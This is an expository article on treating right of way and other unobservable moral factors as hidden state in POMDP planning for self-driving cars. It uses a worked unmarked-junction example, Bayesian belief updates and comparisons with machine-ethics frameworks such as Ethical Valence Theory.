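# Modelling right of way and other unobservable moral factors as hidden state in decision processes

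## Decision processes, hidden state and machine ethics

Autonomous agents such as self-driving cars and care robots sometimes have to act on moral considerations that their sensors cannot measure. One way to handle such a consideration is to treat it as a hidden variable in a mathematical model of decision-making. The agent assigns a probability to each value the variable might take, updates those probabilities as evidence comes in, and uses them to choose its actions.

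In a simple case, two cars, one of them driven by software, reach a road junction with no signs or markings at about the same moment. The software-driven car's sensors measure the other car's position and speed, but none of them measures which car has right of way. The software needs this information before it pulls out.

A moral factor is any feature of a situation that bears on what the agent ought to do, such as right of way, another person's need, a promise or a norm in force. The mathematics for handling such factors comes from the theory of planning under uncertainty, and the moral vocabulary comes from machine ethics, which studies how to build machines whose behaviour meets moral standards.

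### Right of way in law

New York's traffic statute (New York State Senate, *Right of way*, 2014) defines right of way as the right of one vehicle or pedestrian to proceed lawfully in preference to another when the two are approaching and risk colliding unless one lets the other go first. The Illinois General Assembly's *Right-of-way* has the same wording. Right of way is therefore a relation between two road users, and inspecting a single car cannot reveal it.

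Traffic rules mostly specify which driver must wait, rather than which may go. Under California's *Vehicle Code section 21800*, as reproduced by Public.Law, when two vehicles enter an intersection from different roads at the same time, the driver on the left yields to the one on the right, except that a driver whose road ends at the intersection yields to traffic on the road that continues. The *Convention on Road Traffic*, the Vienna treaty of 1968, has a similar rule for countries that drive on the right and lets countries that drive on the left set their own. The treaty text on the Dutch government's law site, Overheid.nl (2016), also defines giving way as not moving on if doing so might force other drivers to change speed or direction abruptly.

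Britain's Highway Code goes further. The rules in its *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* "do not give you the right of way in any circumstance" and only advise drivers when to give way. They also warn of unmarked junctions on side roads and country lanes where nobody has priority. When traffic lights fail, *Using the road (159 to 203)* tells drivers to treat the junction as unmarked and proceed with great care.

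Software can often work out who must give way from what it observes, for example when the local rule is priority to the right and the other car is on the right. But other rules may depend on who entered first, and two cars can arrive too close together to tell. They may also depend on whether a road continues beyond the junction, which a hedge can hide. Under the Vienna treaty, drivers coming out of a dirt track or a private property give way to traffic on the road, so the answer can depend on the legal status of a strip of tarmac, which a camera cannot see.

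Having the right of way also affects what a driver should do without settling it. Under a standard California jury instruction, *CACI No. 701. Definition of Right-of-Way* (2003), on Justia, a person who has the right of way must still use reasonable care to avoid an accident. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* advises drivers never to assume that others will yield, and to give up their own right of way when that will help prevent a collision. This is a good reason to include right of way in a model that also weighs consequences.

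### Markov decision processes

The basic model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes step-by-step choice by an agent that always knows the current state of its world. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, define it by five parts:

- $S$, the set of states the world can be in.
- $A$, the set of actions open to the agent.
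- $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.
- $R(s,a)$, the reward, a number for how good it is to take action $a$ in state $s$.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" refers to an assumption inside $T$: the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that picks an action in each state. The value of a policy is the total reward that an agent following it can expect:

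$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\ \pi\right]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, the process starts in state $s$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible random outcomes. The factor $\gamma^t$ shrinks later rewards: with $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps ahead counts as 8.1. Solving an MDP means finding an optimal policy, one whose value no other policy beats from any state. *Situation-aware Autonomous Driving Decision Making with Cooperative Perception on Demand* (2024) requires $\gamma$ to be below 1, which keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. Abel and colleagues also allow $\gamma=1$, which causes no problem when the process ends after a few steps.

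Board games such as chess and tic-tac-toe, the examples Roff (2018) gives in *The folly of trolleys*, have no hidden state, since the program knows the board, the pieces and the rules. In traffic, the software can't observe the full state, because sensors have limited range, objects block their view, and the scene has changed by the time the software has processed a reading.

Researchers can model traffic by assuming that right of way is observable. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) opens with a car that must learn to obey right-of-way rules in a residential area. On a priority road it should drive through intersections without stopping, and on an ordinary road it should stop at each for exactly one unit of time. One of the paper's stated simplifications is that the vehicle correctly senses whether it is on a priority road. That is a fair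 assumption for a paper about learning rules, but at an unmarked junction the whole difficulty is determining which road has priority.

### Partial observability and belief

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) keeps all five parts of the MDP, but the agent receives observations instead of seeing the state. The POMDP adds a set $\Omega$ of possible observations and an observation model $O(\omega \mid s',a)$, the probability of receiving observation $\omega$ after the agent takes action $a$ and the world arrives in state $s'$.

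What the agent has in place of the state is a belief, written $b$: a probability for every state, given everything it has done and observed so far. It begins with an initial belief and revises it after each action and observation. Roff, following a formulation by Spaan, calls the belief a "sufficient statistic" of the history, which means that the agent can throw the history away once it has the belief. If two different strings of observations lead to the same belief, the agent has no reason to act differently after them. A POMDP policy can therefore map beliefs to actions, where an MDP policy maps states to actions. Its value is a weighted average:

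$$V^{\pi}(b)=\sum_{s\in S}b(s)\,V^{\pi}(s)$$

The term $b(s)$ is the probability the agent initially gives to state $s$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the reward it would expect from following $\pi$ if the hidden state were $s$. The sum uses a single policy because the car cannot tell whether it has right of way, so it cannot choose a different plan for each case. It needs one plan that does well on average, with each state weighted by its probability. That plan can include steps that gather evidence, and Abel and colleagues point out that in a POMDP the value of an action already includes the value of what the agent learns from it.

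The drawback of POMDPs is that they are hard to solve exactly. Abel and colleagues cite proofs that finding the optimal policy is uncomputable in general when there is no time limit, and computable but intractable when the number of steps is fixed. Working systems therefore use approximate solutions.

Roff takes this as a reason to stop discussing self-driving cars through the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a bystander makes one choice, with known results, between one death and five. A car chooses repeatedly, on incomplete information. The junction example supports her on this point, because nobody there faces a tragic dilemma and the moral question is how sure the car should be before it goes.

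### State factors

A state is usually a list of variables, called state factors. The state of a junction might consist of the other car's position, its speed, and who has right of way. Some factors can be visible while others are hidden, and moral factors are included in the same list. Each new factor multiplies the number of states. Ten positions and ten speeds make a hundred states, and adding right of way, with two possible values, makes two hundred.

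Driving research already models factors that are not moral as hidden state. The survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) notes that other road users' intentions are commonly only partly observable. *Interaction-Aware Behavior Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Validated with Real Traffic Data* (2021) describes each car with four variables, the fourth of which represents how conservative that car is. The observations do not include this variable, so the planner must estimate it from what it does observe.

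*Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2025) models a situation closer to the unmarked junction. Its state includes the position, speed and heading of the user's own car, the order in which each of the other vehicles arrived, and whether a pedestrian is in that vehicle's path. The model uses noisy, partial observations to advise a human driver to stop, yield or go. The hidden factor is arrival order, a physical fact from which right of way follows once a traffic rule is in place, and the model does not represent right of way as a separate factor.

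### Two distinctions from machine ethics

The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, restates a classification he first published in 2006. Two of his kinds matter here. An implicit ethical agent behaves acceptably because its makers built safety or honesty into the design. His examples are the devices that warn pilots of the ground or of another plane on a collision path, and the cash machine that pays out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. (The other two kinds are machines whose actions merely have ethical consequences, and full ethical agents, such as adult humans, with consciousness and free will. Nothing in the mathematics depends on a machine being one of those.)

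A car programmed to stop at every unmarked junction, whoever else is there, would be an implicit ethical agent. A car with a state factor for right of way is at least partly explicit, because its calculations include a moral consideration as a named variable and an engineer can read its probability. It still falls well short of Moor's description, because it handles only one consideration in one kind of place and its makers supplied the principle.

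The other distinction is whether designers put the moral content in the reward, so that wrongdoing lowers it, or in a separate constraint, which forbids certain actions or outcomes regardless of their reward. The survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes both. Vanderelst and Winfield took the reward approach when they gave a humanoid robot a version of Asimov's three laws of robotics. They assigned a large negative utility to any predicted violation, with the largest for breaking the first law, which forbids harming humans. Nallur considers the result fragile, since a small change in the code could reverse the robot's priorities. The constraint approach includes "governors", modules that check each plan against fixed rules before the machine may carry it out.

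A planner that loses 50 points for taking another driver's turn will still take it if the gain is large enough or it is unlikely enough to be wrong about whose turn it is. A constraint rules out that trade-off. Nallur counts it as an advantage of constraints that a system able to satisfy them is mathematically certain never to reach the forbidden state. That certainty is harder to achieve at the junction, where the software cannot see whether the state is forbidden. Work on ethically compliant autonomous systems nevertheless uses constraints, treating moral principles as conditions that the planner's policy must meet. With either method, a person chooses the penalty or the rule. Roff thinks it absurd to place a moral obligation on the vehicle and perfectly sensible to question the engineers who set its objectives.

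### Where the idea of a hidden moral variable came from

Moor's article contains an informal version of this idea. Robots lack empathy, he wrote, but designers might compensate with a database of human needs and their behavioural signs, so that a robot could understand people by inference. The formal version grew out of work on agents that are unsure of their own goals. In 2015 Armstrong described an agent that assigns probabilities to several candidate utility functions, one of which is the "true" ethical one, and showed that such an agent can end up avoiding information about which function is the true one. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman responded with an ethical learner that treats the true utility function as part of the hidden state of a POMDP. Right of way is a smaller unknown than the moral standard in Armstrong's work, because it is a fact about one encounter under a standard already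 in place. In that respect it resembles the hidden driver traits in the traffic models.

### The junction example

In an invented example, an automated car and another car reach an unmarked junction together, in a country whose law gives priority to exactly one of them. For the automated car, right of way is either "mine" or "theirs", and each has a starting probability of 0.5. (In Britain the model would need a third possibility, that neither car has it.) The automated car can go, which ends the encounter and brings a large reward if it has right of way and a very large penalty if it doesn't. It can yield, which also ends the encounter and brings no reward or penalty in either case. Or it can look, at most twice, to see whether the other car is slowing, with a small penalty each time.

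| | Right of way is mine | Right of way is theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Initial belief | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward for "go" | +10 | −50 |
| Reward for "yield" | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for each "look" | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability that a look shows the other car slowing | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Probability that a look shows it not slowing | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The first row is the belief $b$, the next three are the reward $R$, and the last two are the observation model $O$. Transitions are simple, since looking does not change who has right of way. The number of looks already taken is a second state factor, which is fully observable. There are so few steps that discounting is unnecessary, so $\gamma=1$.

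The example makes two morally important simplifications. It assigns the +10 as if "mine" meant that the other driver will wait, which the California handbook warns drivers not to assume. *Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections* uses its transition probabilities to allow for drivers who break the rules. The example also uses the −50 to cover both the danger of a crash and the wrong of taking someone else's turn, so the reward alone cannot distinguish a harmless violation from a harmful one.

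## Choosing what to treat as hidden

The junction example uses a single hidden variable for right of way, which keeps the arithmetic short. But "the car does not know who has right of way" can mean that the car lacks a fact, a rule, a moral standard, or knowledge of what the other driver intends. Different evidence bears on each, so a designer has to decide what the variable stands for before choosing any probabilities.

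### Fact, rule, standard and intention

An unknown fact is the simplest case. The software has the correct traffic rule, but it cannot tell which car arrived first or cannot see a give-way sign behind a tree. A better sensor or viewpoint would supply the missing fact.

Even a car with perfect sensors may not know which right-of-way rule applies. Suppose an automated car has just crossed a border, and its sensors show that another car reached the intersection first, from the left. If the local law is first come, first served, the other car goes. If it is priority to the right, the automated car goes. A map of local traffic laws would help, and watching local drivers might, but measuring the arrival times again would not. Informal customs can cause the same problem without a border. *Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections* notes that drivers may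 interpret conventions such as arrival order differently.

The moral standard can still be unknown when the facts and the law are clear. The −50 in the junction example is somebody's judgement of how bad it is to go when the other driver has right of way. Another person might think that taking a stranger's turn hardly matters if it delays the stranger by two seconds and endangers nobody. Measuring the junction more closely would not show which of them is right. Abel and colleagues include the standard in the hidden state as a utility function. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) instead keeps the states and transitions of an ordinary MDP and adds a separate, finite, ranked set of moral theories, such as act utilitarianism.

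Most driving research uses "hidden state" to mean the other driver's intention. *Improving Automated Driving through POMDP Planning with Human Internal States* (2020) divides earlier work into studies of physical variables hidden by occlusion or sensor limits, and studies of states inside drivers and pedestrians, such as intentions and aggressiveness. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) gives each human driver two hidden components, style (conservative or aggressive) and intention (yield or not yield). *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving with Latent State Inference and Spatial-Temporal Relationships* (2020) models a right turn at an uncontrolled T-junction, where yielding depends on the driver's style. Conservative drivers yield if the automated car's path cuts across theirs, or if it approaches the centre of the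 lane faster than 0.5 metres per second, and aggressive drivers ignore it. Right of way is not among the hidden variables.

Intention and right of way can differ in both directions. A courteous driver may yield although the right of way is theirs, and an impatient one may go although it is the automated car's. If the automated car goes, there are four possible results:

| | Other driver yields | Other driver goes |
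|---|---|---|
| Right of way is mine | Lawful and safe | Lawful but dangerous |
| Right of way is theirs | Safe, but it takes the other driver's turn | Dangerous, and it takes the other driver's turn |

The junction example's rewards cover only the top left and bottom right cells. The bottom left cell is the hardest to judge morally, because a driver who slows may be giving up the turn, which would make it acceptable to go, or may just be approaching carefully.

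A planner that tracks only other drivers' intentions misses who has right of way. In *Interactive Autonomous Navigation*, the reward is +2 for completing a left turn, −2 for a collision and a small bonus for speed. A car with this reward loses nothing by going when another driver has right of way, provided that the other driver brakes in time. This is reasonable in a study of safe and efficient turning, but it means that predicting whether a driver will yield is no substitute for knowing who has right of way.

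### Basic and derived right of way

A designer who has chosen to model right of way itself can include it in the state either as a basic variable with its own probability or as a value the software derives by a rule from other variables, some of them hidden.

The junction example uses the basic form. Leaving out the state in which the encounter has ended, its factored state is

$$s=(w,n),\qquad w\in\{\text{mine},\text{theirs}\},\quad n\in\{0,1,2\}$$

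where $w$ is right of way and $n$ is the number of looks taken. That makes six states.

For the derived form, suppose that the law of this invented country gives priority to whichever car arrived first and, on a tie, to the car on the right. The state becomes

$$s=(k,d,n),\qquad k\in\{\text{me first},\text{tie},\text{them first}\},\quad d\in\{\text{left},\text{right}\}$$

Here $k$ is arrival order, which the sensors cannot resolve, $d$ is the side the other car comes from, which they can, and $n$ is as before. That makes eighteen states. Right of way is no longer a variable in the list. It is the output of a function, $w=f(k,d)$, and the reward for "go" depends on that output. With some invented probabilities for arrival order, the function looks like this:

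| Arrival order | Probability | Other car on the left | Other car on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Me first | 0.3 | mine | mine |
| Tie | 0.2 | mine | theirs |
| Them first | 0.5 | theirs | theirs |

If the other car is on the left, the probability of "mine" is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, the starting belief in the junction example. If it is on the right, the probability is 0.3.

The basic model is smaller, and the difference grows as relevant factors are added. If the other car might be coming out of a private drive, and the law makes drivers leaving private drives give way, the derived model needs another two-valued factor and has thirty-six states. The basic model still has six, because it combines every ground for priority into one number.

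The derived form is much easier to check, because a traffic lawyer can go through the six outcomes in the table and say whether each is right. Nobody can check a bare 0.5 that way. To estimate it from data, someone would have to label past encounters by who had right of way, and they would need the rule to do that.

The two forms are also prone to different errors. A basic variable can disagree with facts the car has already observed. If the designer forgets to make the starting belief depend on the other car's side, the belief stays at 0.5 when it should be 0.3. If the designer estimates the variable's probabilities from how drivers behave, it may end up measuring who usually yields instead of who has right of way. A derived variable always agrees with the facts it is computed from, but a mistake in the rule affects every case the rule covers and can't be detected from the belief. If the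 programmer had reversed the tie rule, the software would misassign priority in every tie, a fifth of all encounters, even with perfect knowledge of who arrived when.

Designers can reduce that risk by making the rule a variable too. Suppose the car near the border assigns probability 0.8 to this country's law and 0.2 to a law that simply gives priority to the car on the right. If the other car is on the left, the probability of "mine" is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. An engineer can then see how much of the doubt comes from timing and how much from law, and have the car gather information from the appropriate source.

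The derived form seems better where the law is explicit and depends on a few facts. It also handles British unmarked junctions, where the function can return "nobody". The basic form makes more sense where the grounds for priority are too many or too vague to list, such as when priority depends on custom and hand gestures.

### Factors that stay fixed and factors that change

Right of way stays fixed in the junction example, which makes the planning problem easier. *POMDP-lite for Robust Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Chen, Frazzoli and colleagues, 2016) studies POMDPs whose hidden variables are constant or change only deterministically. It proves that such a model is equivalent to a set of MDPs, one for each value of the hidden variable. The agent keeps a belief over which MDP it is in. The paper's algorithm handled problems with up to $10^{20}$ states.

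The Tiger problem, a standard toy problem in this field, illustrates the idea. An agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one of them. The reward is 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the other and −1 for listening, which gives the right answer with probability 0.85. If the game ends when a door opens, the tiger never moves and the problem splits into two MDPs, one for each position of the tiger. If the game instead restarts with the tiger placed at random, the problem no longer splits this way. The junction example is like the one-shot version. It splits into a "mine" MDP, in which the best action is to go at once, and a "theirs" MDP, in which the best action is to yield at once.

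A hidden value can change in response to events and still be deterministic. In a longer model of the junction, right of way could pass to the automated car as soon as the other car has driven through. Anyone who knew the starting value and what had happened since could work out the present one, so Chen and colleagues' method still applies.

Intentions are harder to treat as fixed, because a driver who meant to wait may lose patience after three seconds. Chen and colleagues list a human driver of unknown behaviour at an uncontrolled intersection among their examples, which is reasonable if "behaviour" means a lasting type, but doubtful if it means the driver's current plan. When a model wrongly treats a factor as fixed, old evidence never loses weight. If the driver slowed twice, the software keeps predicting that the driver will wait, even when both observations are several seconds old. A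 designer who expects such changes should include a probability of switching at each step, although this makes the planning problem harder.

### Keeping the belief small with mixed observability

A plain POMDP keeps a belief over the whole state, including factors that the sensors measure well. Ong, Png and colleagues avoid this in *Planning under Uncertainty for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability* by splitting the state into an observed part $x$ and a hidden part $y$. The agent knows $x$ and keeps a belief only over $y$. The result is a mixed observability Markov decision process (MOMDP).

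Their example is an underwater vehicle with 100 possible horizontal positions, 5 depths and 25 orientations, which makes 12,500 states. A plain POMDP needs a belief with 12,500 entries. If an accurate pressure sensor and a gyroscope measure the vehicle's depth and orientation, the belief only has to cover the 100 horizontal positions. At a junction with ten positions, ten speeds and two values of right of way, accurate measurement of position and speed cuts the belief from 200 entries to two.

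The method is still in use. *Learning to Trust* (2025), for instance, applies it to an agent that receives suggestions from an adviser of unknown reliability, and keeps that reliability separate from what the agent can see. Splitting the state loses no generality because, as Chen and colleagues point out, any POMDP can take this form.

*Belief-Grounded Networks for Accelerated Robot Learning under Partial Observability* (2020) writes out how the belief changes after the agent takes action $a$, sees the observed part move from $x$ to $x'$, and receives observation $\omega$. In the notation used here,

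$$b'(y')=\eta\;O(\omega\mid x',y',a)\sum_{y}T_X(x,y,a,x')\,T_Y(x,y,a,x',y')\,b(y)$$

$T_X$ is the probability of the observed change, $T_Y$ is the probability that the hidden part becomes $y'$ given that change, and $\eta$ rescales the results so that they sum to 1. When the hidden factor stays fixed, as right of way does here, $T_Y$ is 1 for $y'=y$ and 0 otherwise, so only one term of the sum remains.

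Because the formula includes $T_X$, any visible event whose probability depends on the hidden part is evidence about it. If the other car's speed belongs to $x$, and drivers slow more often when they lack priority, then each change of speed already updates the belief about right of way. A designer who also included "slowing" as a separate observation, with the junction example's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, would count the same evidence twice.

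Few quantities are perfectly observable, so the modeller has to decide which are measured accurately enough to include in $x$. Ong and colleagues say this depends on the task. For example, a robot looking for a target it cannot see may treat its own slightly uncertain position as known, because its behaviour depends mostly on where the target is. They add that the value calculated on this assumption is an upper bound on the true value, so any error is an overestimate. At the junction, a ten-centimetre error in the car's own position is harmless, but a half-second error in arrival times matters because arrival order decides who may go.

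### Task model and ethical context

*Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, by Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, introduced ethically compliant autonomous systems, which keep moral information separate from task information. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, by Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, describes such a system as having a decision-making model with the information needed for the task, an ethical context with the information needed for the ethics, and a moral principle that accepts or rejects whole policies. The context might hold a list of forbidden states, penalties for breaking norms or, as in that paper's lane-merging example, models of the other motorists.

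Putting right of way only in the ethical context does not work, even though it sounds like moral information. If right of way is not part of the state, "go when it is mine" and "go when it is theirs" are the same entry in the policy, so no principle can accept one and reject the other. Anything that varies between encounters and that the principle needs to distinguish has to be in the task model's state or follow from it.

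The context can contain only what holds for every encounter. When right of way is derived, arrival order and the other car's side therefore belong in the task model, while the priority rule $f$ and the ban on going when $f$ outputs "theirs" belong in the context. If the law changes, engineers edit the context and leave the task model unchanged.

Right of way also affects how other people drive. A driver without priority is more likely to wait, so the task model needs the output of $f$ to predict what other drivers will do. If engineers write the rule separately for predicting other drivers and for judging the car's own behaviour, they may later correct one copy and forget the other. The car would then judge itself by a different rule from the one it uses to predict others. Both uses should therefore refer to a single definition of right of way.

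### Ethical Valence Theory

Some models have no hidden moral factors and calculate each person's moral position from what the car perceives. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) presents one called Ethical Valence Theory, in which every road user has a claim on the car, meaning a reason for the car not to harm them. The claim is stronger the worse the injury would be. Each road user also has a valence, which ranks how acceptable society would find it to favour that person. A "moral profile" determines how the car trades off claims and valences. Under threshold egoism, the car protects its own passengers unless this puts someone of higher valence at severe risk. Under risk-averse altruism, it protects the person with the highest valence unless this puts its passengers at severe risk.

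The theory applies only in emergencies, when every available action breaks one of the car's duties. It is presented as a "what if" study, without recommending any particular ranking. The illustrative ranking depends on age and type of road user. From highest to lowest, it is young pedestrians, old pedestrians, young passengers, old passengers, adult pedestrians and adult passengers. The car's object classifier is expected to detect such features.

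de Moura, Chatila and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, give a closely related MDP. In both papers the state contains only the automated car's own position, direction, speed and steering angle. Everyone else enters through the reward or the harm calculation, and both papers assume that the car observes other road users' positions without error. The harm to a road user is

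$$h=c\,\lVert v_f-v_i\rVert$$

where $v_i$ and $v_f$ are that person's velocities before and after the collision, and $c$ is a constant for physical vulnerability.

A wrong class can reverse the decision. In one of Evans and colleagues' cases, a car carrying one young passenger and two adults is travelling at 15 metres per second and can hit an oncoming car, a young pedestrian or a wall. If we leave out the oncoming car for simplicity and apply threshold egoism, the car hits the wall. This does its passengers 15.8 units of harm, while hitting the pedestrian would do them none, but the pedestrian has the top rank and would be at severe risk. If the pedestrian is seventeen but the classifier puts their age at nineteen, the decision changes. The ranking treats people over 18 as adults, so the pedestrian drops from first place to fifth, below the car's young passenger. Nobody of higher valence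 is at risk any more, so the car hits the pedestrian at 14.1 metres per second, about twice the model's threshold for severe injury.

The classifier may have been barely more confident of "adult" than of "young", but the later steps receive only the label. A hidden variable for age group would have kept the doubt. It would not have solved everything, since the simulated car decides in periods of half a second and has no time for a second look. The designers would also need a way to rank someone who is probably, but not certainly, seventeen, and an ordered list of classes does not supply one. (Evans and colleagues note that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving forbids distinctions by age. That would prevent this particular error by removing the class.)

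Misclassifying an object does not always affect the decision. De Moura and colleagues assume that a struck pedestrian takes on the car's speed while the car loses none, and they use conservation of momentum for collisions between vehicles. If their 2,185 kg automated car hits a stationary pedestrian at 4 metres per second, with $c$ set to 1 as in their simulation, the pedestrian suffers 4 units of harm and the car's occupants none. If it hits their 1,145 kg small car instead, the small car's occupants suffer about 2.6 units and the automated car's about 1.4. The total is 4 in both cases, so confusing the two does not affect a utilitarian policy, which minimises total harm. It can change the choices of their contractarian and egalitarian policies, which depend on how evenly the harm is distributed.

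Right of way does not strengthen a road user's claim in either paper's examples. Evans and colleagues leave the criteria for valence open, so a designer could add it. The classifier would then have to output who has priority as if that were visible, like a pushchair or a helmet. Priority is not visible at an unmarked junction, and a confident label would hide the uncertainty that the belief in a POMDP preserves.

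### Deciding whether a factor deserves a hidden variable

Every hidden variable enlarges the model and needs probabilities that somebody has to justify. A designer can screen a candidate as follows.

1. Write out its possible values as plain statements, such as "the other car arrived first", and decide whether they concern a fact, a rule, a standard or an intention. If one list mixes two of these, split it.
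2. Check whether the sensors, or a rule applied to what they report, already settle the value. If so, make it an observed or derived factor.
3. Work out the best action, and the permissible actions, for each value in turn. If they are the same for every value, at every point in the encounter, leave the factor out. Right of way passes, since the car should go if it is "mine" and yield if it is "theirs". It would fail if a fallen tree blocked the road ahead, because the car would have to wait in either case.
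4. Ask whether any evidence could reach the car in time. The other driver may be rushing to a hospital, which matters morally, but without a siren or flashing lights the car has no way of finding out. Where the belief can never change, the planner may as well use an average reward. For "go" at the junction this would be 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 50 = −20. If a moral constraint refers to the factor, however, keep it in the state, because the average no longer shows in which cases the car does wrong.
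5. Estimate how much knowing the value would be worth, and compare that with the cost of the larger model.

There is a tested method for the last step. *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer, 2017) simulated a car crossing from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway. The other drivers' hidden traits included a "politeness factor", the weight a driver gives to letting others accelerate. The paper compared a planner given every driver's traits with one that assumed all drivers were the same. The gap between their results is the most that inferring the traits could gain. The gap was significant, and POMDP planners nearly closed it, especially when the hidden traits were correlated with something measurable.

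At the junction, a car that always knew who had right of way would go half the time and yield half the time, for an average reward of 5. A car that always assumed "theirs" would yield every time and get 0, and one that always assumed "mine" would average −20. Looking can therefore add at most 5 to the average reward from the best fixed assumption, before subtracting the penalty for each look.

This comparison measures only what the reward counts. Sunberg and colleagues' reward counts time spent in the target lane and hard braking by any vehicle. A planner with that reward could cut in on a polite driver without penalty if nobody braked hard, and the comparison would not show that it had done anything wrong. When a moral factor enters through a constraint, designers should also count how often a planner without the variable breaks the constraint. At the junction, a car that always assumed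 the turn was "mine" would take the other driver's turn in half of its encounters.

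## Modelling the evidence for a hidden moral factor

The car in the junction example learns about right of way only by looking, which shows the other car slowing with probability 0.8 if right of way is "mine" and 0.3 if it is "theirs". Because right of way stays fixed, the belief update reduces to Bayes' rule:

$$b'(w)=\frac{O(\omega\mid w)\,b(w)}{\sum_{v}O(\omega\mid v)\,b(v)}$$

where $\omega$ is what the look shows, $w$ is "mine" or "theirs", and the sum runs over both values.

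The car starts with a belief of 0.5 in "mine". If it sees the other car slow, "mine" gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and "theirs" gets 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the new belief in "mine" is 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.727. If it sees the other car slow again, the belief rises to 0.877. If it instead sees the other car keep its speed on the first look, the weights are 0.10 and 0.35, and the belief falls to 0.222.

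Only the ratio between the two probabilities matters. Seeing the other driver slow multiplies the odds of "mine" by 0.8/0.3, about 2.7, and would do the same if the probabilities were 0.4 and 0.15. The designer therefore needs to know how many times more often drivers slow when they lack priority than when they have it. Seeing the driver keep speed divides the odds by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, so it is slightly stronger evidence. A car that sees one of each, in either order, ends with a probability of 0.432 for "mine".

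### Where the probabilities come from

The values 0.8 and 0.3 need a source, and road law is the most direct one on entitlement. *Unifying Decision-Making and Trajectory-Planning in Unsignalized Intersections Using Time-Varying Potential Fields* (2026) describes a planner that works out right of way from geometry alone. Another car has priority if it approaches from within a sector on the automated car's right, and the limit of that sector depends on which exit the automated car will take.

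The law determines who should wait, but not how often drivers do. *The Role of Compliance in Heterogeneous Interacting Agents* (2017) found that drivers at a Milan junction without signals failed to respect pedestrians' right of way in 48% of crossing episodes. *Yielding behaviour and interaction at bicycle crossings* (2007) reports preliminary results from 25 Swedish crossings, where 30% of drivers did not yield to cyclists even when signs and markings required it. A designer who assumed perfect obedience might set the probability of slowing to 1 if "mine" and 0 if "theirs", and a single observation would then remove all doubt about who has right of way.

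The missing frequencies can be estimated from recorded behaviour. De Ceunynck, Polders and colleagues, in *Road Safety Differences Between Priority-Controlled Intersections and Right-Hand Priority Intersections*, observed two similar Belgian junctions for 30 hours each. Drivers violated right of way in 27% of interactions at the junction with priority to the right, and in 8% at the one with yield signs. If a violation means the driver without priority went first, and the automated car is equally likely to be either party, then the other driver at the first junction gives way with probability 0.73 when right of way is "mine" and 0.27 when it is "theirs". Seeing the other driver give way there is almost exactly as informative as one look in the junction example. At the second junction the corresponding probabilities are 0.92 and 0.08, so seeing the other driver give way would raise a belief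 of 0.5 that right of way is "mine" to 0.92.

These averages can mislead in a particular encounter. De Ceunynck and colleagues found violations more likely when the driver without priority arrived first. At the junction with priority to the right, violations were also more likely when the driver with priority came from the quieter road. An automated car on the busier road that used 0.73 and 0.27 would therefore be too confident that a driver waiting on the quieter road lacks priority, because those drivers often wait even when they have it. The paper also cites earlier research in which drivers said they yield more often to someone who keeps their speed than to someone who slows down. If so, the other driver's behaviour depends on how the automated car approaches, and frequencies recorded among human drivers may not hold for a car that brakes earlier than humans do.

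Labelled cases could link behaviour to right of way directly, but the labels often record something else. *Large Language Models for Pedestrian Safety* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 3,314 encounters between drivers and pedestrians at 18 Minnesota junctions. One trained annotator had marked whether each driver slowed or stopped to let the pedestrian cross. The paper tested how well language models predicted these labels, and GPT-4o was the most accurate. A driver who wrongly refused to stop has the same label as one who drove on with no duty to stop, so even perfect predictions of the labels would not show who had right of way.

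The labelling in Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*, has a further problem. They infer whether a driver in the next lane will yield to a car changing lanes, and they base the labels partly on which car got through first and partly on the driver's "social value orientation", a measure of how much weight someone gives to other people's interests. The model also receives this measure as an input. They calculate the measure from how far each car advances between video frames, so a driver who brakes counts as more prosocial by definition. Their finding that prosocial drivers yield more is therefore partly built into the method.

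Designers can also train a classifier on labelled images and use its output in place of an observation model. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) does this and proves that, under its assumptions, a perfect classifier reproduces the standard belief update. But a classifier gives the probability of a state given an image, while Bayes' rule uses the probability of the image given the state. To convert between them, the designer has to divide out how common each state was in the training data. If 80% of the training cases were "mine", an output of 0.8 for "mine" is no evidence either way, and a designer who multiplied the car's odds by 0.8/0.2 would wrongly quadruple them.

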